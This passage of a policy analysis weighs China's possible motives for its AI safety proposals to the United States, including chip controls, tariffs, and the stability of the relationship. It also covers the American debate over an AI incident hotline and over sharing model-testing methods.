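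The Chinese foreign ministry says that talks on AI help to build a stable relationship with the United States. Xi's behaviour that week supports this explanation. A day after his ministries condemned the chip rule, he greeted Trump at the airport, and at their meeting he told Trump that his efforts for the relationship "will go down in history". The tariff truce was about to expire, so both presidents had reason to avoid a quarrel.

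A desire for stability explains the mild wording and the timing better than it explains Xi's choice of subject. China was already using the phrase about human control in 2023, when Biden was president. Xi also had easier subjects, such as farm trade, which George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng was relatively straightforward to advance compared with AI and chip controls.

These explanations can all be partly true, and different officials may have different reasons. The wish for standing best explains three years of proposals to other countries, while the wish for stability best explains why Xi repeated the appeal so gently in November. Concern about accidents helps explain why Chinese texts now discuss loss of control in more detail. There is good evidence that Beijing wants looser technology controls, but little evidence that it invented the appeal to get them.

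### What Beijing's next steps could show

China's future behaviour will be better evidence than another statement, particularly when two motives would lead it to act differently.

| Explanation | Behaviour that would support it | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about accidents and misuse | Requiring tests for loss of control before release, or reporting an embarrassing accident at a Chinese laboratory | Passing an AI law that still tests mainly for political content |
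| Looser chip controls | Making AI talks depend on chip licences | Continuing the talks while the controls stay in place |
| A slower American industry | Asking for limits that would bind only the leader | Accepting limits that also bind Chinese developers |
| Standing with other countries | Publicising new proposals but avoiding technical work | Doing useful technical work in private |
| Stability with Trump | Dropping the subject when relations worsen or Trump leaves office | Repeating the appeal during a serious quarrel |

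China's response to the chip rule will be an early test of its motives. If it carries out its threatened countermeasures, it could restrict American imports and leave the AI talks alone, or it could suspend the talks as well. Suspending them would suggest that Beijing values the talks mainly as a bargaining tool. Continuing them would be harder to interpret, since either fear of accidents or a mere desire for calm could explain it. Beijing will have occasions to choose at the G20 summit in December, the end of the tariff truce in January and the licence deadline for data centres in February.

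How Beijing handled an accident at a Chinese laboratory would reveal more about its motives. Reporting the accident to Washington would hurt China's prestige and might strengthen the case for chip controls, so the most likely reason to report it would be concern about safety. But outsiders might never learn of the report if both governments kept it secret.

### The American debate over accepting the offer

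Washington has already accepted a small part of what China proposes by agreeing to the incident channel. Americans now disagree about how much further to go.

Supporters of cooperation mostly want narrow arrangements. Before the Shenzhen talks, Stan reported that a risk analyst saw room for an AI security hotline. Kyle Chan's proposal to begin with non-sensitive technical information is just as cautious. Bessent, who wants the United States to keep its lead, said competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

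Both governments would want to contain an accident quickly, even if Xi made his appeal purely for prestige, so the case for a hotline does not depend on trusting China's motives.

Sceptics expect China to collect information and give up nothing in return. The objection is strongest against Bessent's plan to compare how the two countries test advanced models. An American laboratory that explained its hacking tests might reveal what its newest models can do and which weaknesses it cannot yet detect. Chinese officials could respond by describing their chatbot registration tests, which are already public. The distillation accusations add to this suspicion because a company willing to copy a model's answers would also welcome details of how its makers test it.

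A hotline would reveal much less. A country warning that an agent had escaped would disclose that a laboratory had an accident, but it would not have to explain how the laboratory built the agent. The United States could also start by sharing only the general categories of its tests, then share more if China provided something useful.

Trump's remark about Lutnick points to a different risk. If American officials delay chip restrictions to keep relations friendly, China gains from the dialogue even if no one hands over a secret or agrees to a bargain. The November rule shows that the dialogue did not prevent new restrictions, but it does not show how many restrictions officials postponed or weakened before then. Because trade and finance officials run the AI talks, they could easily be tempted to exchange safety arrangements for concessions on tariffs or chips. Giving the incident channel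 to cybersecurity agencies would make such exchanges harder.
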